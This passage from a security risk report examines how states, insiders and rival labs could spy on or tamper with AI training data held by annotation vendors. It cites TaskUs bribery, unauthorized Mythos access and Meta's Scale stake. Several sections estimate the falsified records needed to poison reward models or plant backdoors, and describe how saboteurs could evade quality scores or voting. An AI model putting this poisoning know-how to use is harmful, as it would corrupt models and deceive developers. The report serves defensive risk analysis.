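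The best-known suspected case is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that has published millions of articles. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, concluded that the network's real audience is chatbots, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). NewsGuard reported that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of their answers.

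Later studies dispute this. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) object that NewsGuard did not publish all its questions, used obscure ones designed to get past safety filters, and did not separate answers that repeated a claim from answers that flagged it as disinformation. They repeatedly asked four chatbots 13 questions. Of the 416 answers, 5% supported a false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site. Nearly all the Pravda citations came from very specific questions that mainstream outlets had not covered. The researchers blame these "data voids", where a chatbot searching the web finds little else.

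In *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, Greene and Shapiro (2026) describe a much larger test, in which five models gave nearly 90,000 answers to 6,000 questions. Fewer than 10% of the answers matched Kremlin narratives, even when the questions were about those narratives, and the rate was lower for ordinary questions about Ukraine.

Data voids can still lead chatbots to give bad answers. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) covers only topics that pro-Kremlin sites promote and mainstream outlets ignore. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each repeated contested or false claims in about 70% of their answers. Mistral presented the claim as true in 48% of those answers and Claude in 28%. The 70% figure is compatible with Greene and Shapiro's much lower one because GDI picked the questions on which chatbots are weakest.

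These audits can't separate what a chatbot finds by searching the web from what it learned in training, and the data-void results mostly concern searching. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the Atlantic Council's research group DFRLab, looks at the training data. DFRLab searched Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers train on, and found 37 English-language Pravda articles there in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. Each monthly release of the archive holds around 2 billion pages, so the share is tiny.

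DFRLab expects the articles to skew future models' answers on subjects that matter to Russia, but it could not test this because the large Meta model it used was trained before most of the articles existed. That model reproduced an article by the Russian broadcaster RT almost word for word, but nothing from Doppelgänger, an older Russian campaign with nearly 10,000 pages in the archive. A Chinese operation called Glassbridge mostly failed by accident, because its pages load in a way that Common Crawl's software can't read.

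Governments that control their own press may have more influence on language models than any network of fake news sites. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues found that 1.64% of the Chinese-language documents in a large public training set matched media coordinated by the Chinese state, about 41 times the rate for Chinese Wikipedia. They then trained a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model further on 6,400 such documents. In nearly 80% of comparisons, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's.

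Commercial models were also more favourable when asked in Chinese than in English, though that difference alone can't establish the cause. These audits date from 2023 and 2024. Messing, one of the researchers, has since found that newer models complete phrases from state media substantially more often.

A state can even plant text on websites it doesn't own. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chance that text posted as a public comment would reach a training set. They multiplied the share of web pages with comments by the chances that a comment survives text extraction and then filtering:

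$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.13\%$$

At that rate, an attacker would have to try to post on about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the data, which is feasible with automated posting. But when the researchers trained small models on comments that favoured one company over another, ordinary instruction tuning afterwards removed most of the effect. In the larger of these models, less than 15% of it remained.

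### Why a state might still choose a vendor

Labs buy example answers from vendors for instruction tuning, among other stages. An attacker who tampers with those answers faces less later training on clean data that could undo the effect than one who posts comments on the web. Labs may also filter the answers less strictly than web pages because they paid for them and expect them to be good.

Compromising a vendor also lets a state target a particular lab more precisely. Text that a state plants on the open web can end up in any developer's model, including those made in its own country, and may take years to have an effect. A state that wanted to put a hidden trigger in one lab's next model would be much more likely to succeed through that lab's vendor.

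An intelligence service could spend a year trying to falsify a lab's training data and achieve nothing. Exposure would also do more damage than being linked to a propaganda website, which a government can easily dismiss. If an agent were caught falsifying the data, sanctions and arrests could follow. The lab would then recheck everything the vendor had delivered, and the service would probably lose any access it had been using to read the lab's plans.

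A state that wants to tilt a model's politics would usually do better to publish content than to compromise a vendor, and one that wants to delay a rival has faster methods than tampering with labels. The strongest reason to go through a vendor is to plant a backdoor in a particular lab's model.

Souly and colleagues warn that adversaries could infiltrate the contractors who supply fine-tuning data, but they give no example and call the practicality of such attacks "less well studied". Neither Rando and Tramèr nor Sanderson and colleagues describe a real case of a state tampering with a vendor's data. DFRLab's evidence is about the open web. Such tampering could still have gone undetected.

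### Ratings

States have moderate intent to plant a backdoor through an annotation vendor, and low intent to use one to slow a rival or tilt political answers. The motive for a backdoor is clear, and the SolarWinds and xz attacks show that some attackers will spend years getting hidden access to software. Russia and China have just as clear a motive to tilt answers, but they can publish whatever they like without compromising a vendor. Intent to slow a rival could rise quickly in a crisis, especially if one government believed another was close to superintelligence.

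These states have moderate capability. The best intelligence services could get into most vendors, so their capability would be rated high if the goal were theft. But to change a model, they would also need the altered data to survive training they can't see, and the experiments don't settle whether it would.

States also have only a moderate opportunity to do this. Anyone who passes a vendor's entry tests can falsify a few judgements, but a lasting backdoor would probably take hundreds or thousands of records, perhaps in more than one stage of training. So a state would need someone with access to whole deliveries, or several contractors working together.

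## Insiders and people recruited from outside

An insider is anyone with legitimate access who misuses it. At a vendor, insiders can include contractors, subcontractors' staff and people who got the job under a false name. States and criminals can recruit insiders or plant them, and some insiders act for their own reasons.

### Motives and positions

Insiders may act for money, out of grievance, political conviction or curiosity, or on someone else's behalf. A contractor may sell screenshots, a reviewer may delete files after losing a promotion, and an annotator with strong political views may slant judgements. Someone who shows friends an unreleased model may mean no harm. A government may place an agent among the applicants, and an employee may copy files for a future employer. Bribed employees both want money and serve whoever pays them.

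The damage depends more on the insider's position than on the motive. Vendors organise their work differently, but a typical division would look like this:

| Position | Can usually read | Can usually change |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor | Instructions for one project, and the questions and answers on their own screen | Their own judgements and written answers |
| Reviewer | Many contractors' work, and the answers to hidden quizzes | Other people's judgements, and who passes the checks |
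| Project manager | The client's full instructions, schedules, messages and staff lists | The guidelines contractors follow, and who joins the project |
| Engineer | Databases that may cover several clients, and access keys | Stored records, scoring scripts, and sometimes the logs that would reveal a change |

A contractor can read a client's instructions as easily as a manager can, but has far less power to change the data. A contractor who judged 15 comparisons an hour for 29 hours a week, and falsified one in 20 to avoid notice, would produce about 22 false records a week. It would take about ten weeks to match the 212 records that corrupted Rando and Tramèr's reward model, and nearly two years to match the roughly 2,100 that affected the final model. A reviewer who could overwrite the work of 20 such contractors, and falsified the same share, would reach 2,100 in five weeks.

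### Bribes at TaskUs

In May 2025 Coinbase, the largest US cryptocurrency exchange, disclosed that criminals had bribed overseas support staff to hand over customers' records. Some of the staff worked in Indore, India, for TaskUs, a Texas company that runs customer service for technology firms. With the records, the thieves could pose convincingly as Coinbase employees and talk customers into transferring their money. The theft affected more than 69,000 customers, and Coinbase expected it to cost between $180 million and $400 million.

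*Inside the $400 million Coinbase breach* (Weiss and Roberts, 2025) reports an exchange of messages with someone who claimed to be one of the hackers. He said his team had bribed the agents and collected the data, while other groups deceived the customers and shared the proceeds. Two security researchers who had also spoken with him found him credible. He described the hackers as part of "the Comm", a loose network of teenagers and people in their twenties. The hackers demanded $20 million from Coinbase to keep quiet, but it refused and offered the same sum as a reward for information leading to arrests and convictions.

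A lawsuit against TaskUs alleges that one employee began stealing records in September 2024, about three months before the date Coinbase had given (Weiss, 2025, *Suspect in Coinbase hack kept data for more than 10,000 customers*). It alleges that she and an accomplice then recruited colleagues, and that team leaders and operations managers also took part. The hackers allegedly paid $200 for each photo of a customer's account, and she allegedly took 200 photos on some days.

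At that rate she would have earned $40,000 in a day. A source told Weiss and Roberts that TaskUs workers in India earn $500 to $700 a month, so this would have been more than four years' wages. If she took a separate photo for each of the 10,000 customers whose data was on her phone, the hackers would have owed her alone $2 million. The lawsuit may overstate the rate, or the hackers may not have paid for every photo.

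TaskUs calls the allegations "entirely without merit" and says it found only two employees who stole data. But in January 2025 it laid off 226 people who worked for Coinbase in Indore. The lawsuit claims that TaskUs did so because it couldn't identify everyone involved, and that it later dismissed the human resources team that was investigating. TaskUs says it reported the theft to Coinbase immediately. In December 2025 Coinbase's chief executive announced the arrest of a former support agent in India, according to Bloomberg's *Coinbase Says Former Agent Arrested In India Over Exchange Hack* (2025).

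The case is relevant because TaskUs is also an annotation vendor. It advertises red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and human feedback for training models, and it describes one project that involved an unreleased model. TaskUs told investors that its AI services revenue in the last quarter of 2025, months after the theft became public, was 45.9% higher than a year earlier. The accounts of the bribery concern only customer support, but an annotator can also photograph a screen with a phone, and the vendor's software would not record it.

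Criminals would find photos taken by an annotator harder to sell than those taken by a support agent, because any fraudster can use a customer's bank details but only the few organisations that train models would value a page of grading instructions. Criminals are therefore more likely to bribe annotators who can see the public's personal data, such as those who reviewed conversations with Meta's chatbots. A state or a competing developer might pay for the instructions.

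A vendor can't reliably pick out in advance who would take a bribe, but it can limit how many people see a project. Suppose one person in 100 would accept, and each decides independently. The chance that at least one of *n* people with access would accept is

$$P = 1 - 0.99^{\,n}$$

If each person approached has a 1% chance of agreeing to help, the chance that at least one agrees is about 39% with 50 people and about 87% with 200. The 1% is a made-up figure. TaskUs admits to two thieves among the 226 people it laid off, which is a similar rate, but nobody has said how many people the hackers approached. The calculation also assumes that people decide independently, which may not be true if the lawsuit is correct that the first thieves recruited their colleagues.

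### Curiosity and Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a few members of a private group on Discord, a chat service, gained access to the model. Anthropic had withheld it from general release because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and had offered it to selected organisations to help them secure their software. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) revealed the access two weeks later, when the group was still using the model.

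One member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group combined that person's access with a guess at the model's web address. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, reports that the guess relied on details of Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) attributes the guess to the group's familiarity with the addresses of other Anthropic models and doesn't mention Mercor. Both may be true, since the group could have learned from the leaked files how Anthropic writes its addresses. A lab checking what the hackers took from Mercor would probably have worried about datasets long before the format of a web address.

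The group, which collects information about unreleased models, reportedly said it was only curious. It used Mythos for harmless tasks such as building simple websites, according to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*. Bloomberg's source also claimed the group could use several other unreleased Anthropic models. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that the access went beyond the vendor's environment or affected its own systems.

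None of these accounts identifies the contractor's employer, so it may not have been an annotation vendor. But annotation vendors also give contractors access to unreleased models, and people who want to see new models early have a reason to apply for such work.

Curious insiders can be harder to catch than thieves, because they send no ransom note, offer nothing for sale and use the model much as a legitimate tester would. This group became known after someone spoke to a reporter. An insider's good intentions do little to prevent misuse once they share access, because they can't vouch for everyone else in the group. One member who needed money could have sold the access without telling the others.

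David Lindner, head of information security at the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people probably had legitimate access to Mythos through the organisations Anthropic had chosen. He thought a leak was bound to happen, which fits the calculation above. He also said that if "some random Discord online forum" could get in, China must have done so already. That doesn't follow, because the group had a contractor's login and a Chinese intelligence service may not have had one. But the case suggests that such a service could have got in by recruiting one contractor.

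### Grievances, pay and conditions

The best-known accusation of sabotage against an AI insider comes from ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. ByteDance says that a doctoral intern tampered with the code of a model-training project in June and July 2024 because he was unhappy with how resources were allocated. It dismissed him in August and later sued him for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) and a public apology, according to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024). He has repeatedly denied the accusation. Chinese companies rarely sue interns, especially for so much money, according to Insurance Journal (2024).

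According to online rumours, the sabotage affected more than 8,000 processors and cost millions of dollars. ByteDance called the rumours exaggerated and said the intern had not affected its commercial projects or online services, according to TechNode's *Doctoral intern dismissed for disrupting ByteDance AI training* (2024). Legal experts thought the sum ByteDance later claimed in court matched its direct losses, including wasted computing power. Although ByteDance had reason to play down the damage in public, it had none to do so in court, so its claim is probably near the upper limit of its losses.

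The intern allegedly changed code inside the company that was training the model. The closest equivalent at an annotation vendor would be an engineer who maintains RL environments or scoring scripts. An annotator with the same grudge could only falsify one judgement at a time, and reviewers or other annotators would correct many of them.

Annotators have many reasons to be unhappy. In the US survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, median pay was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. Among those surveyed, 86% worried about meeting their financial responsibilities and a quarter relied on public assistance. Two thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, but only 30% said they were paid for that time. More than a third believed they were training AI to replace them in their own jobs.

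A union and an advocacy group ran the survey, and dissatisfied workers may have been more willing to take part. The survey also provides little evidence about the doctors and lawyers whom vendors now hire for expert work. Even so, if a vendor's workers resemble those in the survey, many of them have good reason to complain.

Low pay is not evidence of disloyalty, since most badly paid people never steal from their employers. The cases above also don't suggest that insiders are especially poor. The ByteDance intern was a doctoral student working at a leading technology company, and nobody has reported that the contractor in the Mythos case wanted money.

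Sergio Garcia, who investigates cryptocurrency crime, told Weiss and Roberts that low wages make support agents easier to bribe. This is plausible, because a small bribe means more to someone on a small wage. But if the hackers really paid $200 a photo, an agent could have earned more than a month's wages from a few photos, even if TaskUs had doubled those wages. A vendor that mainly suspects its lowest-paid workers will also neglect the engineers and managers who could do far more harm, and give honest annotators another reason to resent it.

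### False names and borrowed accounts

North Koreans have been taking remote jobs at foreign companies under false names since about 2018, according to Fortune (2025). Their main purpose is to earn money for a government under heavy sanctions. Some workers have used their access for espionage or to extort money over stolen data, but Okta's *How AI services power the DPRK’s IT contracting scams* (2025) describes these cases as outliers. Okta also found that the workers' helpers use AI tools to improve job applications. Some of these helpers live in Western countries and run "laptop farms", where they keep the computers that employers send to new staff.

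One such helper, Christina Chapman, pleaded guilty to wire fraud, identity theft and money laundering. Newser's *How Fake N. Korean Remote Workers Infiltrate Tech Jobs* reports that US prosecutors say her network deceived at least 300 employers. She helped North Korea steal more than 70 Americans' identities over three years. On those figures, workers used each stolen identity at about four companies on average. Her network was one of several, so the total number of employers deceived must be higher.

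An identity check may not stop these workers if a real person takes it for them. Fortune interviewed a man one team had recruited to appear at video meetings while its members did the work. He said they wanted to use his identity to get past background checks. Security Alliance's *From North Korean IT Workers to IT Recruiters* describes a version that is easier to repeat, in which recruiters approach people through freelance sites such as Upwork and Freelancer, guide them through registration and identity checks, then take over their accounts or control their computers remotely. The work then seems to come from the verified person's internet connection.

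There is no widely reported case of North Korean workers at an annotation vendor, but remote work at a firm such as Surge would suit them. They also seek work outside programming. KELA's *Espionage Exposed* describes one operator who received freelance offers in structural engineering, mostly from American clients. Annotation vendors need specialists of that kind to write and grade answers.

A North Korean annotator who only wants wages has good reason to do accurate work. That work may benefit the model, although the vendor could be breaking sanctions by paying for it. But the North Korean government might later ask the worker for copies of the instructions, or for a few false judgements.

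People also rent accounts for ordinary reasons. A worker in a country where a vendor doesn't recruit may pay to use the verified profile of someone elsewhere, who may see this as harmless extra income. Security Alliance's examples come from general freelance sites, so they don't show how common this is among annotators. Whatever the renter's motive, renting an account is a compromise even if every judgement is correct, because the client's confidential material reaches someone the client never approved.

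Borrowed accounts also help a saboteur in two ways. A vendor's quality scores belong to the account, so someone who takes over a highly rated account inherits its reputation and doesn't have to spend more than a year earning trust, as Jia Tan did in the xz project. Someone who controls several accounts can also defeat majority voting. If a vendor gives each comparison to five contractors and keeps the most popular answer, one person with three accounts can decide the result whenever all three are assigned the same comparison.

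A vendor can make this harder by repeating identity checks at random during the work and looking for multiple worker accounts paid through the same bank account. But stricter checks mean collecting more passport scans and videos of faces, the kind of data the Mercor thieves claimed to have taken in bulk. Deleting these files after each check would leave less to steal, but also less evidence for a later investigation.

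### Mistakes, cheating and sabotage

Most bad annotation probably comes from people trying to do the job properly. In the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 87% said they were regularly assigned tasks they had not been adequately trained for. Among workers whose tasks came with an estimated completion time, more than half felt the estimate was often too short for accurate work. A lab that finds many errors in a delivery should ask how the vendor trained its workers and how much time it gave them before suspecting sabotage.

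Cheating for pay is deliberate, but it usually isn't an attack on the model. To earn more per hour, a contractor may click at random, or paste in a chatbot's answer and claim to have written it. This can still be a security problem, because a contractor who pastes a lab's confidential questions into another company's chatbot has disclosed them.

A saboteur wants to influence what the model learns, and has to do the rest of the job well to keep their access. Ordinary quality scores are therefore good at identifying careless workers and cheats, but a saboteur may still get an excellent rating. Which items a worker gets wrong is a better sign of sabotage than the overall score.

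Suppose a contractor judges 400 comparisons and gets 20 wrong, an error rate of 5%. Thirty of the 400 concern drug interactions. If the errors were spread evenly, one or two would fall among those 30. If 12 do, and all 12 favour the more dangerous answer, the vendor should investigate even though the overall error rate looks fine. The instructions on drug interactions may be confusing, so the vendor should compare the contractor with others who judged the same questions. If they made the same mistakes, the instructions are the most likely cause.

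The vendor's response should depend on whether it finds honest mistakes, cheating or sabotage. Workers who make honest mistakes need better instructions, while work done by cheats needs replacing. If the vendor finds sabotage, it has to tell the client and recheck everything the person could have changed, which for an engineer might include several clients' data. Investigating every careless worker as a saboteur would leave the vendor too little time to investigate actual sabotage.

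### Counting each insider once

The Coinbase theft could go on a list of attacks by criminals or on a list of attacks by insiders, but it was one theft. Anyone who adds up the risk from each group has to subtract the overlap:

$$P(\text{criminals or insiders}) = P(\text{criminals}) + P(\text{insiders}) - P(\text{both})$$

In an invented example, a vendor has a 6% chance each year of a theft by criminals and a 5% chance of a theft that involves an insider. Both figures include the same 2% chance that criminals bribe an insider. The total risk is 9% rather than 11%, because adding the two figures counts that 2% twice.

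When ranking possible attackers, it makes sense to count recruited insiders under whoever recruited them. Without the hackers, the support agents in Indore would probably have had no buyer for the records and no reason to photograph them. Someone a government places at a vendor likewise counts under that government. Insiders who act on their own initiative are a separate group, which includes those who steal first and look for a buyer later. Going by published accounts, the contractor in the Mythos case also belongs in this group, since no criminal group or state is known to have recruited anyone.

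One precaution can stop several kinds of attacker, so security spending has to be judged against all of them together. If contractors can open only the tasks assigned to them, a bribed contractor, a curious contractor and a planted agent will all see less. A vendor may therefore have good reason to spend heavily on insider precautions even if few of its insiders would act alone.

### Ratings

These ratings cover only insiders who act on their own initiative. Insiders recruited or planted by criminals or states count towards those groups' opportunities instead.

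Independent insiders have high intent to look at or share things they shouldn't, and low intent to damage data. In the Mythos case, a contractor at one of Anthropic's suppliers apparently looked at or shared such things merely out of curiosity. The evidence for sabotage is a single accusation against an intern at a company that trains its own models, and the intern denies it. Intent to do damage could rise at a vendor that had just cut pay or dismissed many people at short notice, particularly if the dismissed workers kept their logins for a few days.

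Their capability is moderate. Any contractor can photograph a screen, but most could see other projects or alter enough records to affect a model only if the vendor had left a security gap. Engineers would rate high because they may already be able to change scoring scripts and the logs that record those changes.

Opportunity is high, since insiders have legitimate access by definition and the large vendors give it to thousands of new people.

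## Rival labs and the vendor's owners

A company that wants to know what a competitor is training can legally buy part of the competitor's annotation vendor or hire the people who run it. Meta did both at Scale AI in June 2025, and within days several of Scale's other big clients were reportedly preparing to leave. Nobody has reported that Meta looked at anything it shouldn't have.

### Meta's deal with Scale

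On 12 June 2025, Scale announced that Meta was investing $14.3 billion, which bought Meta a 49% non-voting stake. Earlier reports had put the price at almost $15 billion. Nusca (2025) called the deal "the world's most expensive acqui-hire", meaning a purchase made mainly to hire a company's staff.

Alexandr Wang, Scale's co-founder and chief executive, left to lead Meta's work on superintelligence but stayed on Scale's board. *OpenAI plans to continue working with Scale AI* (Nolan, 2025) reports that he told staff he would take a few colleagues with him but didn't say which. Nolan also thought Wang was Meta's main gain from the deal. If so, Meta didn't buy the stake to read other labs' projects, but the purchase still brought it close to them.

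Google was Scale's largest client. It paid Scale $150 million in 2024, about 17% of Scale's revenue, and had set aside $200 million for 2025, according to Reuters figures cited by the business site Verdict. After the deal, it reportedly planned to leave and began asking Scale's competitors to take over the work. Microsoft and xAI were reportedly considering the same. These reports rest on unnamed sources, and neither Google nor Microsoft would comment.

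OpenAI at first said it would keep working with Scale. Its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told a conference in Paris that OpenAI bought from many vendors and didn't want to "ice the ecosystem" over acquisitions. Days later, OpenAI confirmed that it was phasing Scale out. A spokesperson said Scale had supplied only a small fraction of OpenAI's data, and that OpenAI had concluded over the previous six to 12 months that it needed more expertise than Scale could provide (Metz, 2025, *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal*). It had turned to newer vendors, including Mercor.

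OpenAI's account of why it left Scale is believable, even though it had a reason to avoid blaming Meta in public, because news outlets had already reported that it was cutting back. Its exit is therefore poor evidence that a vendor's ownership drives clients away. Google's exit is better evidence, because Google had planned to spend a third more with Scale than the year before.

Scale's interim chief executive, Jason Droege, tried to reassure clients on 2 July that Meta was a customer like any other. "There's no preferential access that they have to anything," he said, according to Tech Edition's *Meta’s investment doesn’t change Scale AI’s priorities, says new CEO* (2025). But *Meta Befriends Scale AI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the agreement as giving Meta "priority access" to Scale's data operations. This might mean only that Meta's projects get annotators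 first, which wouldn't show Meta other clients' files. Even so, the two accounts conflict, because Droege denied preferential access of any kind. He knew the terms of the deal but also had a business reason to reassure clients.

### Scale since the deal

Scale survived, though it depends less on labelling than it did. In July 2025 it laid off 14% of its workforce, according to Gizmodo. Two months later Droege said that Scale had grown every month since the deal, according to Axios' *Scale AI's Jason Droege* (2025). He put revenue from the AI applications Scale builds for companies and governments at $200–300 million, and called the data business "very, very large". Growth every month seems inconsistent with a sudden loss of Google's business, so Google may have left gradually, or other customers may have bought more.

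A year later, Scale said its applications business would overtake its data business within 18 months. It hired Francis deSouza, previously chief operating officer of Google Cloud, as chief executive. The Next Web's *Scale AI hired a cloud salesman as CEO* (2026) treats this as a move away from labelling. But deSouza expected demand for labelling to keep growing, according to Axios' *Scale AI taps former Google Cloud executive as new CEO* (2026).

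It is unclear how many of the labs left completely, or how many have come back. Scale AI (2026) says its data supports model development at "many of the major frontier labs", which fits Faisal's account. But of the four customers Estrada named in December 2026, only Meta is a frontier lab. Wang is now chairman of Scale's board as well as Meta's chief AI officer, so the conflict of interest that worried clients in 2025 remains.

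### Why clients left without evidence of misuse

Verdict describes developers who feared that giving Scale proprietary data would expose their strategies to Meta, a rival, and Metz describes a similar worry. Neither account mentions a fear that Scale would deliver bad data on Meta's behalf.

Spying is a more sensible fear than sabotage. The labels Scale sold to AI developers cost up to $100 each, so Google's budget for 2025 would have bought at least two million. Someone who saw only the totals for each subject, without reading any labels, would learn a lot about what Google thought its Gemini models did badly. To spoil the data, Scale's managers would have had to tell staff to do bad work for a client, which would have left witnesses.

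A client can have good reason to leave even if it thinks misuse is unlikely. Let *p* be the chance that the vendor's new owner learns something valuable about the client, *L* what that would cost the client, and *C* the cost of moving the work elsewhere. Moving makes sense if

$$p \times L > C$$

If moving would cost a client $10 million and a leak would cost it $500 million, the client should leave when it puts the chance of a leak above 2%. The vendor can't prove that the chance is lower, because nobody can audit a director's private conversations. Moving is also cheap for a lab that already uses several vendors, as Google did.

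Meta had owned a small part of Scale since May 2024, when it and Amazon joined a $1 billion funding round. Google still planned to spend more with Scale after that. But in 2025 Meta's stake grew to nearly half, and Scale's chief executive left to run AI research at Meta, which competes with Google.

Meta's large stake in Scale gives it some reason to protect the other clients' secrets, but probably not enough to reassure them. Suppose that, after paying its contractors, Scale keeps 30% of what a client pays. Losing Google's $200 million would then cost Scale $60 million a year, of which Meta's share is about $29 million. A lab spending billions on its models might gladly accept that loss to see a rival's plans. The stronger deterrent is that every other lab would leave if Meta were caught, and Meta would lose much more of its $14.3 billion investment.

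A vendor can also become more dependent on its owner when other labs leave. For example, a vendor might get 15% of its revenue from each of five labs and 25% from other customers. If one of the labs buys a large stake and the other four leave, the share of revenue that comes from the owner rises from 15% to 37.5%, even if the owner spends no more than before. The vendor then has more reason to do what the owner asks, and the labs that left have less reason to return.

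### What an owner can learn

A non-voting stake, a seat on the board and a group of former employees give a competitor different kinds of information.

| Source | What the competitor can learn | How long it stays useful | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-voting stake | Accounts and budgets, if the investment agreement provides them | As long as the competitor holds the shares | The terms of the agreement |
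| Board seat | Sales by client, forecasts, plans for new products | Renewed at every meeting | Leaving the room, or papers without client names |
| Former staff | What each client asked for, and which methods worked | Perhaps a year or two | Confidentiality agreements, which can't erase memories |

A non-voting shareholder can't elect directors or dismiss the chief executive, and the stake alone gives it little information beyond what is in the accounts. The shareholder can still have influence, because managers listen to whoever owns half the company, particularly if that owner is also a major customer.

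Directors learn more, and they owe the company a duty to keep it confidential. Wang owes Scale this duty while Meta pays him to make its models better than everyone else's. Even if he never discloses another lab's spending forecast, he will still know it when Meta next decides what to invest in. He could leave the room whenever the board discusses Meta's rivals, and Scale could replace clients' names with letters. But there are only a handful of frontier labs, so the one that spends $200 million would still be easy to identify.

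Former employees know the most detail. Wang had run Scale since 2016 and presumably knew more about the leading labs' training data than almost anyone outside them. A project manager who follows him to Meta may remember that another lab spent four months on a rubric for legal work and then abandoned it, which would save Meta four months. This knowledge goes out of date, whereas a board member keeps getting new information. Most of what Wang knew about unreleased models in June 2025 must have lost its value by now because the labs have since released them.

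The law does little to stop people from using what they remember. In June 2026, US federal judge Rita Lin dismissed for the second time xAI's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of poaching employees and encouraging them to steal secrets. She held that asking a new hire to talk about past work isn't the same as encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). A lab that wants to know how a vendor works for its rivals can hire the vendor's managers and ask fairly general questions.

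### What contracts can prevent

A lab can protect itself better before the vendor gets a new owner than after. Many contracts let a customer leave if control of the supplier changes, but a 49% non-voting stake may not count as control. A lab could instead ask for the right to leave without penalty if any competitor buys more than 5% of the vendor or hires one of its senior executives. It also needs the right to have its old instructions and datasets deleted, because otherwise the vendor would still hold years of material after the lab leaves.

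A vendor can reduce the everyday risk of accidental leaks between clients by using separate teams, so that the managers who serve Google can't open Meta's folders, and vice versa. It can also log who opens each file and let the client's auditors read the log. A lab can go further by keeping the work on its own platform, which also protects the work from thieves.

An owner could still get better service than the vendor's other customers. A vendor has a limited number of good cardiologists and experienced reviewers, and it could quietly assign the best of them to its owner's projects. The other labs would get honest work of slightly lower quality and might never know why. For an owner that wants to hold its rivals back, this is much safer than falsifying anything, because every vendor has to decide who works on what. A lab can reduce the risk by naming the reviewers it wants in the contract,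 or by sending the same sample of questions to two vendors and comparing the results.

Labs that leave a vendor because of its owner may move to a less secure one. OpenAI was relying more on Mercor in June 2025, and nine months later thieves took Mercor's data. A rival's stake and weak security are separate risks, so a lab has to check a new vendor for both.

### Scale's lawsuit against Mercor

On 3 September 2025, less than three months after the Meta deal, Scale sued Mercor and Eugene Ling, Scale's former head of engagement management, accusing them of stealing trade secrets. Scale alleges that Ling copied more than 100 documents, including strategy documents about customers, to a personal Google Drive while he was in contact with Mercor (Claims Journal, 2025). Ling allegedly met Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, while still working at Scale. In its complaint, Scale calls the documents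 "a roadmap for unfairly competing with Scale" (quoted in Law360, *Scale AI, Inc. v. Mercor.io Corporation et al*, 2025).

Mercor's co-founder Surya Midha said the company had hired many people from Scale but had no interest in Scale's secrets. According to Axios' *Scale AI sues rival "unicorn" Mercor* (2025), he said Ling had told Mercor about old documents in his drive. Midha said Mercor had never opened them and had offered to have Ling destroy them. Scale replied that this would destroy key evidence. It asked the court for damages, the return of the documents and an order barring Mercor from using them.

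Scale's allegations remain unproven, with no widely reported ruling or settlement. Even if they are true, Mercor wanted to win customers, not to find out how a lab trains its models. The labs could still be affected, because a vendor's strategy for selling to a lab often includes what the lab wants and what it is unhappy with. If a lab moved from Scale to Mercor to keep its plans away from Meta, Mercor might already have had some of those plans.

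The case also shows how little effort such a theft would take. A senior employee can copy 100 documents in minutes, and the copying may not set off an alarm if the employee already has permission to read them. The best time to look for copying is when someone resigns, and a vendor that loses many people to one competitor should check what those employees opened in their last few weeks.

### The alleged spy at Rippling

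The most detailed accusation of one company using a spy inside another comes from a different industry. Rippling and Deel both sell software for managing and paying staff. In March 2025 Rippling sued Deel, alleging that Deel had paid Keith O'Brien, a payroll manager in Rippling's Dublin office, to pass on confidential information. Deel denies this.

O'Brien has admitted to spying for Deel. In a court statement described by Fortune (2025), he said he communicated with Deel's chief executive, Alex Bouaziz, several times a day, received $6,000 in November 2024 and was then paid monthly. He understood that Deel wanted information on Rippling's strategy and customers. When Rippling became suspicious, he said, Deel's lawyers advised him to destroy his phone with an axe and move his family to Dubai. An Irish judge found that he had "blatantly" breached court orders by destroying the phone but declined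 to punish him, partly because he had since cooperated, according to CTech's *Deel ‘spy’ avoids punishment as Irish court targets company’s CEO*.

Deel, however, claims that O'Brien was a whistleblower who had raised concerns about Rippling's business practices, and that Rippling pressured him to lie. His testimony is therefore important, and in July 2026 Deel asked a US court to exclude it because he had refused to answer more than 100 of its questions and requests. The judge, Charles Breyer, denied the request in September and sent Deel's most serious counterclaims to private arbitration, as Stan (2026) reports in *Deel loses bid to bar key witness in Rippling spy case*.

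Breyer had already allowed Rippling's racketeering and trade-secret claims to go ahead, according to Bloomberg Law's *Rippling to Advance Corporate Espionage Suit Against Deel* (2026). That ruling means only that the allegations would break the law if true. Rippling also had a setback in March 2026, when an Irish judge removed three Deel executives as defendants in the Dublin case, according to The Irish Times' *Deel executives can be removed as defendants in espionage case* (2026).

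If Rippling is right, its rival Deel got a well-placed spy for little money. Rippling's *Federal Court Rejects Deel's Ploy to Evade American Justice*, a one-sided account that quotes Judge Breyer's order at length, puts the promised payment at €5,000 a month. That is €60,000 a year, less than many companies pay for one market research subscription. A competitor could make the same offer to a project manager at an annotation vendor, who would know what several labs were buying.

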